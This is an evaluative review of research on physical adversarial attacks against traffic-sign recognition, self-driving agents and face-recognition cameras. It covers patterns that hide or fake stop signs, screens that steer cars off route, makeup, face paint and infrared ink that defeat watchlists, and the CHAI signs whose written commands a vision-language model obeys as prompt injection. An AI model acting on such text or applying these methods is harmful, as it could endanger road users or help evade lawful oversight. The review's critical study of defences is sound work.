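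In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning strip of infrared lights in front of a sign. The spinning strip is nearly transparent to a person, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright shape. An attacker could switch the shape on remotely for one chosen car. The attack is limited to dawn or night because the camera has to keep its shutter open for at least one full turn of the strip. Kühr and colleagues tested the attack on two signs and 12 image-classification models at distances of up to 20 metres, and propose infrared filters as a defence.

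*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) revisited RP2 and put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each given photographs from four distances, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second. A car that stores signs would normally have detected this one long before it got that close.

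Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the four-car study, tested production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. To make an appearing attack, the team steered an image generator towards pictures that YOLO v5 detects as a chosen road sign, with a separate penalty for giveaways such as the word "STOP". The results look like logos or street art, and some include pandas.

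The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and drove two cars from leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. Some posters stood directly ahead and others to the side. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, they drove away and made sure the car had cleared its stored signs, so one success could not carry over into the next.

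The four-car result still stands, because the same storage that defeats a hiding attack helps an appearing attack. Storage may not have been the main reason for the 97%, though, because the false speed limit already worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness when the researchers tested it with their own camera and YOLO v5. Storage would matter a great deal for the false stop sign at night, when it worked in only 47.8% of frames. With five independent chances, that rate would produce a false sign about 96% of the time. Ma and colleagues did not try the stop sign on the cars, because one of the two could not recognise stop signs.

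The posters are fairly conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, so most people would not obey it. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. A saboteur who did not mind being noticed could put up an ordinary fake speed-limit sign without any computation, and the car would presumably read it just as well.

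The bigger change is that the new pictures transfer better to other models. In simulated scenes, SIB's appearing attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the model it was computed for, but less than 5% of the time on most others. The new pictures averaged 82.7% across eight detectors, seven of which were not used to design them. Ma and colleagues say they do not understand why the new pictures transfer so well. If the reason also applies to patterns that hide signs, a new hiding attack might succeed more often than the three older attacks did in the four-car test.

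## Does a fooled model make a self-driving car act dangerously?

If a driver-assistance system misses a stop sign, the symbol doesn't appear on the dashboard, but the driver can still brake. A self-driving car might run the sign. Whether it does also depends on the software between the detector and the car's controls, which researchers have often left out of their tests. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work on hiding road objects from self-driving cars had measured only the detector's errors, not whether a car would then break a traffic rule or hit anything.

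### From a detection to a movement

The car's tracking software typically starts a track after an object has appeared in H frames in a row, and deletes it after the object has been missing for R frames in a row. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research design sets R at 40. If a pattern hides a sign in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, it hides the sign for R frames in a row with probability pᴿ. For p = 0.9, that is 53% with R = 6 but 1.5% with R = 40. Real frames are not independent, which improves the attacker's odds, but the pattern must still hide the sign for R frames in a row.

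Many self-driving cars also carry lidar and radar, which measure the distance and shape of objects and which a flat printed pattern barely affects. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes makes the camera miss them 30% of the time, and the lidar independently misses them 2% of the time. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses the pedestrian 0.6% of the time (0.3 × 0.02), while a car that waits for both to agree misses them 31.4% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.98). Waiting for both reduces braking for false obstacles, so a designer can't simply choose the rule that misses fewer pedestrians. Lidar helps less with signs, because it can detect a plate beside the road but generally not what is printed on it.

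The planner may also use a map that lists the signs, or a satellite position that shows where the route goes. Many cars and simulators carry out the plan with a PID controller, which weighs the current gap between the wanted and actual direction, the sum of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. The command therefore doesn't just copy the model's latest output. A driver may also supervise the car, or a remote operator may supervise several.

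### Hiding a stop sign for long enough

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with patterns from the best published attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs in each of nine distance bands, then made a simulated car miss its stop sign at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

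The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, even though one of them hardly worked. But wherever the car stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the attacked one, because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car still had room to stop.

The most successful attack, on the detector YOLO v2, hid the stop sign 71.2% of the time. But the detector missed an unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same distances, because it found no stop signs beyond 20 metres. The attack therefore raised the miss rate by about five percentage points.

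A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Under hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. Hiding the sign only when the car is closer than this achieves nothing, because the car has either begun to brake or can no longer stop in time.

Wang and colleagues used this to redesign the attacks, computing each pattern only for distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector can see a sign. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes in the simulated views, because earlier attackers had given every size equal weight. A sign of real width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a steady speed, the number of frames showing the sign at a given size is proportional to 1/s², so a car has far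 more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large one.

The results for the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, computed for the detector YOLO v5, show the effect of both changes:

| Speed | Approximate braking distance | Sign run, original pattern | Sign run, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 0% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 0% | 100% |

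The faster car is easier to attack because it has to detect the sign from farther away, where patterns that hide signs work better. The 10% result at 25 mph also required an extra penalty on abrupt changes in the pattern. Across all the redesigned attacks, the share of tests in which the car ran the sign rose from zero to about 70%.

Even the original pattern's zero success rate depended on the car's settings. With hard braking, the pattern failed under every tracker setting. But when Wang and colleagues had the car brake more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the pattern made it run the stop sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. A car braking this gently needs about 36 metres to stop, so it must detect the sign while the sign still looks very small.

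The same software gave pedestrians less protection. An older T-shirt pattern, designed without considering tracking or braking, caused the simulated car to hit the wearer in 47% of runs on average. The redesigned version raised that to 82%. The car relied on its camera to detect the pedestrian, so lidar or radar might have prevented many of the collisions.

All these attacks were computed with full knowledge of the detector, and the driving was simulated. The four-car test described earlier used the older patterns, so it doesn't show how a production car would respond to the redesigned ones.

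### Steering commands that the car ignored

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs, or agents, without changing their code. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from a yearly competition in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and all three drive by camera, without lidar. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the parameters of the models inside the agents but nothing about the rest of the software. They computed patterns for a patch on the road surface to try to stop the car or steer it out of its lane.

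The attack meant to stop the car worked against all three agents. Wong and colleagues repeated the test with TCP three times and got the same result, and the car drove on normally when the patch contained random noise. A version of the pattern that didn't allow for differences in colour and light also failed. They computed a separate patch for each agent, so the method carried over between agents, but they did not show that one printed patch would stop all three.

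Steering was much harder to manipulate. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's model plan a left turn into the opposite lane, but the car kept going straight. TCP and NEAT have a rule that compares the model's planned direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead. The rule prevented the turn even when the researchers bypassed the model and fed in a constant left turn.

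With TCP's rules switched off, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still followed the road with its rules off, probably because of its PID controller, but a constant false direction got through the controller and took the car out of its lane. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a GPS route shows which way the road goes but not whether it is clear. An agent can use the route to reject a left turn that isn't on it, but not to reject a sudden stop, which might be for a child. Designers also generally treat stopping as the safe response to doubt, which an attacker can exploit. A car that halts on a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, but on a fast road it could cause a crash.

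CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the patches, so Wong and colleagues turned off its lighting effects on them. This gave the attacker an advantage that would not be available on a real sunny road.

### Attacks that stay in view

The "Dirty Road" attack of 2021 showed early on that steering can be vulnerable. It targeted lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A patch on the road surface made these systems steer out of the lane within a driver's reaction time, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026). A rule like TCP's may not help much here, because a car can drift a metre or two into the next lane while still pointing roughly along its route. The driver is then the main safeguard, and at 60 mph the car travels about 27 metres every second before they react.

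A patch on the road is in view only until the car passes it. JackZebra, a simulated attack in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids this limit by displaying patterns on a screen on the back of another car, which drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A camera beside the screen films how the victim responds, and software switches between patterns for five steering directions to correct any error. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a chosen destination without a crash.

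In CARLA, the attack took the car to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two agents, TCP and SimLingo, a newer agent that combines vision and language. It succeeded on 25 of 26 attempts with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. In most tests, the attackers had the model's parameters. In a smaller test on four routes, patterns computed on one version of TCP also worked well on two others, though this is a weaker test of transfer than trying them on an unrelated product.

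TCP is the agent whose GPS rules defeated the attack by Wong and colleagues. The screen is a stronger attack than a fixed patch because it stays in view and adapts to the car's responses. Its patterns were meant to cause corrections of no more than 18 degrees, which might not have triggered those rules. The teams also used different CARLA releases and routes, and neither tested which of these differences mattered. A run with a blank screen on the car in front would show how much the car behind tends to follow another vehicle even without an attack.

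Sun and colleagues also tried the patterns on a small indoor model car, with TCP running on a separate computer and a phone displaying them. The car was supposed to drive straight. Its steering averaged 20.5 degrees left with the "left" pattern, 13.1 degrees right with the "right" pattern, and 1.4 degrees without a pattern. This shows that a pattern on a real screen can steer a real camera-guided vehicle, but not that it can lead one across a city.

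The hijacked cars in the simulation ran no red lights, but on two of five occasions they failed to stop again at a stop sign after the car in front had moved off. The main danger to a passenger is where the car ends up. A defender has more time to respond to a wrong route than to a missed stop sign, because a car several streets off its route is easy to detect from its position alone.

Persistence mattered in a different way in *Dynamic Deception*. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern disguised as a red camellia on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts to make SimLingo stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They computed the pattern on a surrogate model, YOLO v5. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians who each wore half the pattern also failed to stop the car when they stood still, but they stopped it in 5 of 10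 runs when they walked along with it.

An ordinary picture of the flower, split between the same two pedestrians, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two pedestrians in plain shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between the computed pattern's five stops and the ordinary picture's three could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a red shape that stays in view can confuse this agent than that the computed pattern adds much to the effect.

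Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose SimLingo because it was the only one of 27 available agents that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there was no sign. They suspect that only one did so because the competition's penalty for running a stop sign is low. An agent that ignores real stop signs is a poor guide to how a car on a public road would handle false ones.

### When the model has the last word

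SimLingo and TCP are end-to-end agents, in which one learned model turns camera images into a planned path. Such a model may have no separate sign detector or tracker, and so no list of objects to keep a sign on record through a few bad frames. But an end-to-end system can still include the later checks. Wong and colleagues reviewed nine open-source agents from the competition and found that newer ones tended to plan a path and pass it to a controller, whereas earlier ones often produced steering commands directly.

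*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that have no such check. Each of the four planners scores a fixed set of up to 16,384 possible paths and picks the one with the highest score. The best paths often have similar scores, so a small change to the image can give a dangerous path the highest score. No later step checks whether the chosen path would cause a collision. The paper's attack, DERAIL, uses the planner's parameters to push its choice towards speeding up, leaving the road or braking suddenly.

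In one test, the attacker changed every pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. In the other, a single pattern, added to the images digitally, covered half of the visible area of a nearby vehicle. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the self-driving car's fault.

| Planner | Altered camera feed | Simulated patch |
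|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The large effects require an attacker who has already broken into the car's camera feed. The patch is more feasible for a stranger and had a much smaller effect, although a tenfold rise for DiffusionDrive is still worrying. Bouzidi and colleagues never printed the patch, and they ran their tests in NAVSIM, a simulator that replays recorded traffic and scores each plan without showing the car new images as it moves. A real car makes a new plan many times a second and can correct a bad one, unless the pattern fools it again.

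Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on small physical robot cars, each with a single camera, driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. For most of the attacks, they assumed an intruder had already broken into the software. The largest steering error, 0.72 on the robot's own scale, came from overwriting the model's steering command. A perturbation recomputed as the robot drove caused an error of 0.42, but computing it also cut the robot's frame rate by 68.5%.

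In the only attack from outside the software, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track, and the robot followed them with an average steering error of 0.27. The model was following lane markings as its designers intended, and the false lines were not computed to exploit it.

Some newer driving models also write out their reasons before they choose a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, by corrupting the written instruction that the models receive along with the camera images. Without access to the models' parameters, they scrambled words, changed capitalization and added typos, but kept the meaning. In a simulator where each of the car's actions affected what its cameras showed next, the corrupted text pushed Alpamayo 1 measurably farther off course in 72% of 50 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%.

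The corrupted text caused more collisions and wrong-lane driving, but a car can go off course by this measure without crashing. The attacker also needs access to the text input, which someone beside the road normally doesn't have. A simple program that corrected spelling and formatting before the text reached the model made the attacks succeed much less often.

Under attack, the models' stated reasons were only weakly linked to their driving. Sometimes the reasons changed but the path did not. In other cases the car went badly off course while its stated reasons stayed almost the same, so a remote operator who relied on them to spot trouble could miss the failure.

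### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model can read the words in an image as well as recognise the objects. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with signs that carry short, readable commands. In its driving example, a car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it. The car should brake, but the attacker holds up a sign telling it to proceed.

The attacker in this study had no access to the model's parameters, but knew its standing instructions and could test signs on it beforehand. Burbano and colleagues used another language model to suggest wordings, then searched for the wording and colours that worked best across many images. They tested DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action.

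| Model inside DriveLM | Images | Wrong action without a sign | Wrong action with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used in the search | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | New | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL | Used in the search | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| InternVL | New | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The researchers measured these rates by inserting the sign into still images and recording the model's answers, so no car moved. InternVL, the smaller model, was wrong about a third of the time with no sign at all, and the attack raised that by only about 20 to 25 percentage points. The paper's highest figure, 95.5%, is for a drone that follows cars, but the figure in its own tables is closer to 92%. Burbano and colleagues also showed printed signs to a small robot car and report success rates of 87% or more.

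The model in CHAI reads the sign correctly, as a person would, unlike a model fooled by an adversarial perturbation. But it then follows a stranger's words as an order, which security researchers call prompt injection. Defences against perturbations try to keep the model's output the same when pixels change slightly, or to smooth away patterns that carry no meaning for people. They leave readable text on signs intact, which is necessary because a car also needs to read "road closed". A car could instead treat written words as information about the road that never overrides the detection of people ahead. Even a simple rule against moving while any sensor detects a pedestrian ahead would block the attack at the crossing, regardless of the language model's output.

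Instructions and perturbations aren't perfectly distinct. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a sign with the word "Proceed" failed, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. A sign's appearance therefore matters as well as its meaning. A defence that made the model less sensitive to colour might stop some of these signs, but the attacker could still look for better words.

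### Cars with several kinds of sensor

None of these experiments used a robotaxi or any other full-size self-driving car. The agents that Wong and colleagues attacked had no lidar, and the robot cars had one camera each, so we can't apply the success rates to a vehicle that compares several cameras with lidar, radar and a detailed map. Such a car should be especially hard to fool with a flat picture of an obstacle or a pattern that hides a pedestrian, provided that its software allows data from one sensor to override data from another.

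That condition is not always met. Three of the nine agents in Wong and colleagues' review feed camera and lidar data into a single learned model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an earlier simulated attack on one of them, Transfuser, in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes was meant to make the car speed up and hit the pedestrian. The pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, an unusually easy position for the attacker. Still, lidar data is only one input to a learned model, which may give more weight to the camera. A separate check that brakes for any solid object in the car's path does not depend on how the model weighs its inputs.

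Sun and colleagues also cite work on physical objects that cause matching errors in both camera and lidar, and on false lidar signals designed to agree with the camera. Fooling both sensors at once takes more equipment and more knowledge of the car, but such attacks can't be ruled out.

CHAI is the result most likely to matter for cars with many sensors, if they use a language model to make decisions. Lidar can detect the sign and the people on the crossing, but not whether the car should obey the words on the sign. The harm such a sign could do depends on what the language model controls. If the model only suggests a route, the sign could send the car the wrong way, but if it also decides when to move off, the sign could send the car into the crossing.

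None of this evidence includes remote operators. They could probably deal with a robotaxi that has stopped for a patch on the road, and might notice one that was following a strange car across town. But they would have almost no time to respond to a missed stop sign. At 35 mph, a car 35 metres from the sign is 15 metres, or about one second, from the point where it must start braking.

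## Can a pattern on the face defeat surveillance face matching?

A plate reader distinguishes a few dozen characters, and a car's sign recogniser distinguishes a fixed set of signs. Face-matching software has to recognise people who were not in its training data, often from one reference photograph. It turns each face into a vector and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A pattern on the face can change the vector's direction, but to defeat a surveillance camera, it has to change the direction enough to prevent a match in nearly every frame.

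### Similarity and the threshold

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their directions to compare. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) used a distance threshold of 0.42, so two faces matched if their similarity was at least 0.58.

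Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the watchlist contains a wanted man with the vector (1, 0, 0) and a stranger with the vector (0, 1, 0). The wanted man walks past the camera three times. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity equals the numerator of the formula.

| The wanted man's face | Vector | Similarity to himself | Similarity to the stranger | Result at a threshold of 0.58 |
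|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0 | Matched as himself |
| With pattern A | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.48 | 0.36 | No match |
| With pattern B | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.48 | 0.64 | Matched as the stranger |

Pattern A is enough for dodging, since the man's match score against his own entry only has to fall below the threshold. To impersonate the stranger, his score against the stranger's entry also has to rise above the threshold.

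The difference is much larger with real vectors. With three numbers, about 21% of possible directions are close enough to the stranger's to match. With 512 numbers, two random directions nearly always have a similarity within 0.15 of zero, so almost none are close enough. An impersonator therefore has to reach a small region around the stranger's vector, while almost any direction works for a dodger. Dodging can still be hard, because most of the face remains visible and keeps the vector near its usual direction.

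### One check at a door, many frames in a street

A face-recognition lock often makes a one-to-one check, comparing the visitor with the person they claim to be. An intruder has to impersonate that person, because someone who dodges recognition stays locked out. A surveillance camera makes a one-to-many search, comparing every passing face with every entry on a watchlist, so a wanted person benefits from dodging recognition.

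A longer watchlist makes it easier to avoid a match, because the operator needs a stricter threshold to limit false alerts. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera each day and the watchlist has 1,000 entries, which makes 10 million comparisons. If one in 10,000 comparisons between different people passes the threshold, the system raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. To cut that to ten, the operator needs a threshold that only one in a million of these comparisons passes. The pattern then doesn't have to lower the match score as much. At a threshold of 0.85, the system in the earlier example would miss the man even with his face bare.

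Video gives the operator many chances to match the same person. To reduce false alarms, Guetta and colleagues' system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. Even under this rule, a pattern that prevents a match in 90 frames out of 100 fails, because the other ten exceed the seven required. A person trying to avoid recognition is in much the same position as a saboteur trying to hide a stop sign from a car that stores signs.

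### Eyeglass frames and makeup

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested printed eyeglass frames. The frames covered 8% of the face image, according to *Accessorize in the Dark*, a later study by Cohen and Sharif that used the same frame shape. The 2016 team needed the target model's parameters, and the frames looked odd. An airport guard can also ask people to take their glasses off.

Guetta and colleagues looked for a disguise that a guard would not notice. They used one open model, FaceNet, as a surrogate to find which part of a person's face mattered most for recognition. They then added makeup to that part in a photograph, using only everyday techniques and colours, such as brown contouring, and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the real face.

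Ten men and ten women, all on the watchlist, walked down a corridor past two cameras connected to a different model, ArcFace. In the frames where it detected a face, ArcFace recognised them 47.57% of the time without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup, and 1.22% with the computed makeup. The random makeup was about as strong as the computed makeup, or stronger, so the effect came mainly from where the makeup was applied.

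This is the best published evidence that someone could evade a watchlist camera, because it combines a real walk, video, an alert rule and a model that the attacker did not use to design the disguise. However, one man appears to have come within one recognised frame of triggering an alert. The system recognised him in 5.22% of his frames overall and in 8.7% of those from one camera, which fits six recognised frames out of 115. He might have triggered an alert by walking more slowly and appearing in more frames.

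Guetta and colleagues also designed each participant's makeup from a photograph of that person, and their participants were all aged 20 to 28. They tested only one target model, so the 1.22% is weak evidence about other models.

### Face paint on twenty people

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work on anyone's face and that people could paint on themselves. They used broad stripes and chevrons, varying only their width, angle and colours to lower the similarity between pictures of the same person. They then tested the patterns on ten models. In simulation, an AI image generator painted the patterns onto photographs of 32 people, and the best pattern cut the models' average accuracy to 26.2%.

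The effect was much weaker on real faces. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of 20 people in five poses and at two distances, wearing either no paint, a random pattern or one of two optimised patterns. The table shows how accurately some of the models matched photographs of the same person.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first version | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
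| FaceNet, second version | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

TransFace and EdgeFace are transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks that make up most of the list. In simulation, the best pattern made all three transformers wrong more than half the time. On real faces, all three stayed above 90% accuracy. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are much more robust, but IResNet18, a small convolutional network, did better than any of them, so the transformer design can't be the whole explanation.

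Poor transfer also doesn't explain why the real paint did so much worse than the simulation. The researchers had computed the best pattern on TransFace itself, and TransFace's accuracy with that pattern was 49.7% in simulation but 90.7% on real faces. Most of the effect disappeared even on the model the pattern was made for.

The photographs may account for some of this loss. They were sharp and evenly lit. The team took all of each person's pictures on the same day and tuned each model's threshold to that session. The paint lowered the similarity scores noticeably, but often not enough to fall below the threshold. A dim, blurred street picture scores closer to the threshold even without paint, so the same paint might succeed more often on the street. But a street camera that took dozens of pictures would need only a few of them to match.

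Several participants said Face ID would not unlock their iPhones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Face ID has an especially strict threshold, which could explain these reports, but they did not measure how often unlocking failed. They also acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide a person better.

### A patch on the forehead and a phone at the mouth

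In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch without using any model's parameters. They started with a blank patch, tried adding random soft spots, and kept whichever spot most reduced the similarity score from ArcFace. This took roughly 10,000 queries, which would take more than eight hours at the 20 queries a minute that Microsoft's free face service allows, and passers-by can't see a street camera's scores.

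Ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera. ArcFace, the model the patch was designed against, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which played no part in the design, in 92% to 99%. Attacks rarely work better on an unfamiliar model, but tests on image files suggest that FaceNet is easy to fool. When the researchers pasted a stranger's forehead onto each face, without computing a pattern, FaceNet failed to match 68.2% of the pairs and ArcFace 5.7%. With the computed patch, FaceNet failed on 86.4% and ArcFace on 80.7%. The face-paint results also show that FaceNet is easy to fool, so success against it is weak evidence that a pattern will transfer to a modern product.

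The pattern's effect on ArcFace would not be enough to hide a wanted person either, because ArcFace still ranked the right person first in about a third of frames. If those scores also passed the threshold, the system would recognise the person in seven frames within a few seconds.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera. Their attack, DiPA, displays a patch on a phone screen that the person holds near their mouth. They computed the patches on three open models, including ArcFace, without access to the camera's software. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

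The best version of DiPA made the camera report the wrong identity in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods also shown on the phone. Leonenkova and colleagues say that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people, but they give no figures for these controls.

The 56% came from a version with a total variation penalty, which keeps the pattern smooth. The version without it reached 48%. The paper argues that smoothing is unnecessary on a phone screen because the pattern doesn't have to survive printing, but the smoothed version did better in the paper's camera tests. The difference is only ten trials, and with five volunteers it could be chance.

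Of these experiments, DiPA comes closest to testing a deployed product, but that product controls access. The volunteers were authorised users standing in front of the camera, and an attack succeeded when the camera failed to recognise someone it should have let in. A wanted person in a street would have to keep the phone in place at the right angle for every camera they passed. A 56% success rate in single trials would again leave many frames in which the system could match the face.

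### A reflection of someone else

The oldest trick in this research is Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a ghost seems to stand on the stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, put a sheet of glass at 45 degrees between a camera and a face, with a tablet below it showing somebody else's face. The camera recorded both:

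captured image = (1 − R) × real face + R × reflected face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% here. If both faces are equally bright, the reflected one supplies 9% of the light in the picture. If the tablet's picture is ten times brighter, the two faces contribute about equally (0.09 × 10 = 0.90 against 0.91).

The "real" faces were photographs on a laptop screen, so no living people took part. Before testing five open models, the researchers set each model's match threshold so that 1% of comparisons between different people would pass.

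| Model | Frames accepted as another person | Frames accepted as the reflected person | Videos with at least one frame accepted as another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 13.67% | 0% | 81% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 7.26% | 27% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 5.52% | 22% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 2.84% | 19% |
| MagFace | 0.04% | 0% | 2% |

ArcFace looks the most vulnerable, but it never matched the combined face to the person on the tablet. Nearly all of its errors were matches to a third person, who appeared in neither picture. Such errors don't help an intruder who needs to pass as one particular employee, but in a watchlist search they could send the police after an uninvolved person.

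The videos show how repeated attempts help an impersonator. AdaFace accepted only 5.52% of frames as the reflected person, but 22% of videos contained at least one such frame, enough to open a lock that requires only a single match. However, the threshold was very lenient. It would let in one stranger in a hundred without any trick, which is poor security for a lock, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test stricter settings. With a looser threshold that let 5% of strangers through, the share of frames accepted as another person rose to between 0.55% and 32.75%.

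The attack needs equipment within about a metre of the camera, so it could work at an unattended kiosk but not on a crowded pavement. The glass and tablet also fooled most of the software that Fitzsimmons and Czajka used to check for a live face.

### Cameras that use infrared light

Like many plate readers, some face-recognition cameras use an infrared lamp. Ordinary makeup barely shows in near-infrared images, and coloured patterns appear in shades of grey. Researchers had thought these simpler images might make infrared systems harder to fool.

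Cohen and Sharif fooled infrared face recognition with grey patterns printed on eyeglass frames, adjusting for how their printer's greys look to an infrared camera. In physical tests, mostly with full knowledge of the model, 98.33% of dodging attempts and 77.77% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Against a model trained to withstand patches, dodging still worked 96.66% of the time, but impersonation fell to 36.66%. The difference fits the geometry, since training would have to keep a face's vector in its own region to prevent dodging, but would only have to keep it out of one other region to prevent impersonation.

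The glasses' success depended heavily on the face recognition model. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, recomputed the glasses on image files. In one dataset, glasses made for the ResNeSt model dodged it 97.64% of the time, but dodged LightCNN only 12.46% of the time and two other models never. Glasses made for LightCNN dodged a retrained version of it 82.91% of the time. The attack transferred well between closely related models and poorly otherwise, which is discouraging for anyone who doesn't know what software a camera runs.

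Xie and colleagues' own attack uses a transparent ink that absorbs infrared light. Like a ghost plate, the inked face looks normal to a person but not on camera, where the ink shows up as dark patches on the skin. The researchers chose the shapes and positions of four patches using scores from repeated queries to the target model. They also simulated how skin reflects the lamp's light, and the attack did much worse without this simulation.

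The researchers filmed volunteers turning their heads by up to 30 degrees. The computed ink caused a wrong identification in 82.46% of frames, averaged over four models, compared with 64.18% for the glasses and 45.84% for randomly placed ink. Results varied widely between models. Random ink caused errors in 90.91% of frames on ResNeSt, so success against that model is weak evidence for the method. On the retrained LightCNN, random ink worked in 13.89% of frames and computed ink in 80.05%, which is much better evidence.

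The test covered only cameras that use a wavelength of 850 nanometres. Skin and ink can look different at other wavelengths, and an attacker can't tell which wavelength a camera uses by looking at it. Ink that absorbs infrared also doesn't work against a camera recording in visible light, so someone who walked from a dark street into a lit station would need another disguise.

### Distance, crowds and unknown software

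Nobody appears to have published a test of a computed face pattern against a police force's live watchlist system. Even the makeup and DiPA experiments took place at short range with one participant at a time. On a street, a face may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Distance would blur a fine pattern, but it would also remove some of the detail used for matching, so nobody can say in advance whether it would help or hurt the wearer overall. Passers-by would block the face in some frames, which would make dodging easier.

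The choice of software probably matters more. The same face paint left one model with 48.7% accuracy and another with 97.2%. Most of the experiments used open models, some of them old, rather than the products police forces buy. People wearing a disguise also can't tell whether it is working, and may only learn that it failed when a police officer approaches them.

Suppliers also replace their models, and a pattern that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. The police can keep footage and search it again later, so someone who wants no record of attending a protest has to defeat every model that might process the footage for as long as it exists.

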